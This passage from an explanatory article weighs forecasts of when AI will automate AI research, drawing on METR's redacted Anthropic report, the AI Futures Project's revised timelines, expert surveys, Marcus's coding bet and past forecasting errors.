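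From this Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One can get the same figure by taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given such a speed-up by November a chance of less than 4%. They concluded that the model was wrong and tried several ways of extending the new trend:

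| What the method extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift as reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| How much of Anthropic's research AI does at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The uplift gained with each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of AI improving its own software, by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
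| The August model, using only simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Several of these dates rely on data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's benchmark scores exaggerate its progress, or its staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress without much more hardware, which is one of the main points in dispute.

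The earliest date is also the least robust. The researchers ran many simulated futures and discarded those in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 did not match their estimate. This left a small, unusually fast minority, so the date is only as reliable as that estimate. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later because the simulated growth was less steep.

METR's range for the company's acceleration is 1.3 to 3, and applying the 80% share to both ends gives a contribution from AI of between 1.2 and 2.4. The low end would not have been surprising, since Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. When a noisy measurement contradicts a model, it is usually sensible to doubt both. The authors said they had not worked out why their model failed. They published in a hurry and asked readers to report errors.

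### What METR could not publish

METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of very fast AI progress complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

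Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing details of what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

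METR said its estimate could be too high because the company's progress may have other causes, growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index consists of tasks that a program can check. The estimate could also be too low, because automation was still increasing and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in practice. METR did not expect a shortage of computing power, data or ideas to stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

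For debugging, the point about checkable tasks is the most important of these. Such an index measures work like repairing a bug that comes with a failing test, but not work like noticing that a page count is wrong when nobody has written down the rule. A company could therefore double its rate of progress on the index while improving much less at finding logic bugs.

Some evidence of acceleration doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well the curves predicted results not used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This supports the claim that progress has sped up, but leaves open whether AI's own work on AI research is now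 the cause, as the 2027 forecasts require.

These forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as they can. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed. If the companies do slow down, a Superhuman AI Researcher might not arrive by the end of 2027, and nobody would know whether the forecast would have been right without the slowdown.

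### People who expect it later

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that the dates should move earlier but thinks some people have overreacted. In a later post he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He also questions why the report changed so many minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

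In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might fail completely. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now says it is making strong progress towards that date. A company's target is weak evidence about timing, because it also serves to motivate staff and attract investors. But this one comes from people who can see OpenAI's unreleased models, and it is later than most of the dates the AI Futures Project now gives.

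Other researchers have doubted that automated research would speed up progress so much. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The median expert put it at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%. These forecasts predate the agents of 2026, but they show that people could accept very capable AI researchers without expecting explosive progress.

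In October 2025 Karpathy said that AGI was about a decade away and that agents still lacked too many basic abilities to work like an employee. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reason to expect slow change. They separate the invention of a method from its use in products and its spread through the economy, and expect the spread to take decades, as it did with electricity. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and disputes that the abilities are as advanced as the forecasts assume.

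Their argument about adoption doesn't conflict with an early Automated Coder, because the AI Futures Project's milestone concerns one company that has the best models and whose code was largely written by its own agents. A bank whose payment system nobody fully understands may need years to document what the system should do before it can let an agent repair it. Software is still one of the easier places for a new method to spread, since a company can install a coding agent in an afternoon.

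In the largest surveys, AI researchers give much later dates. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a survey a year earlier, the date for a 50% chance was 2060.

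The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The two dates should be about the same, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. The gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording and had no settled view of the timing.

Their forecasts for particular coding tasks may have been more reliable. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model without help. Neither question covered finding faults in code someone else wrote. In a 2016 survey by the same group, the median forecast for when AI would write clean Python code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, was about eight years away, or 2024. OpenAI's Codex was writing such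 code in 2021.

### Marcus's bet

In 2022, Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI did not exist by 2029, and Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Marcus would concede if AI passed at least three of five tests. One was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or conversations with a non-expert user, without just combining existing libraries. The others involved understanding films and novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not accept, but Marcus reused the coding test in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that runs to the end of 2027.

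Passing the coding test is much harder than replacing engineers. By Dijkstra's arithmetic, a machine can get only about one line in 100,000 wrong if it is to have a 90% chance of writing 10,000 lines without a bug. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying the seL4 kernel, which is a little smaller than Marcus's program. Engineers would fail this test too, so an AI company would be happy to replace them with a machine that failed it.

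The non-expert user also makes the test harder because a shopkeeper would not mention the empty shop, so the machine would have to think of that case and ask. The result is hard to judge too, since tests cannot show that 10,000 lines contain no bugs, and a proof would need a specification that the shopkeeper couldn't check. In practice the judges would probably let people use the program for a while and see whether anyone complained. A machine might pass that version of the test fairly soon, at least with programs that few people use.

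### How earlier forecasts have fared

Some forecasts of the past few years underestimated how fast AI would improve. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by year's end. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had abandoned her forecast, though no model had yet reached 24 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that take people longer than eight hours, and she did not believe that agents would still be at 24 hours after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

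The correction may have been too large, and her January forecast, which looked far too slow after seven weeks, may turn out to be closer than the one that replaced it. Todd's estimate for the strongest models available late in the year was 30 to 40 hours, which is above her January median but within her January range. Nobody can settle the question, because METR can no longer measure such long horizons well.

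Cotra also observed that long projects usually split into parts that several workers can do at once, so agents that can handle 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of almost any size. A one-hour task such as debugging a failing test doesn't split this way, because each step depends on what the previous one revealed. If that also holds for bugs that take a person a week, agents' debugging could lag behind their ability to build large programs. Agents can test several guesses about a bug's cause at once, though, which a single engineer can't.

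An older forecast of hers was too slow because it underestimated how quickly training methods would improve. In 2020 she estimated that companies could afford to train an AI capable of transforming the economy in about 2050. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who found that she was close on spending and on the price of computing. But she assumed that better methods would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes training about 4 times as efficient, and the second makes it 243 times as efficient. The doubling time in the three-number model is also a growth rate, so a similar error there could spoil that forecast too.

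*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In April 2026 its authors judged that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%. Even three quarters of the scenario's speed is faster than most of them had expected. Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication and that the other authors' medians were later. He suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

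The 65% average includes a large miss on uplift, the measure closest to engineers' work. A post on Second Thoughts, a website about AI, objected that the average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. A defender of the scenario replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. The authors attribute part of the shortfall to having overestimated uplift at the start. That makes the scenario's growth rate look slightly less wrong, but it also shows that experts did not know how much AI was helping engineers even at the time.

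The group's forecasts have changed a lot. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 at the start of 2026, mid-2028 by April, and November 2027 by August. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to January 2030. In August he was glad that he had set an earlier forecast later than his model suggested, but by November his median for the much more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Revising forecasts often is better than refusing to revise them, but dates that change this much can't be relied on to be accurate to within a few months.

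In 1954, IBM promised that FORTRAN would virtually eliminate debugging, but it set no deadline, so nobody could say when the promise had failed. The August model is easier to check because it requires an uplift of 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June. Measuring that uplift will take engineers at a leading AI company who are willing to work without AI.
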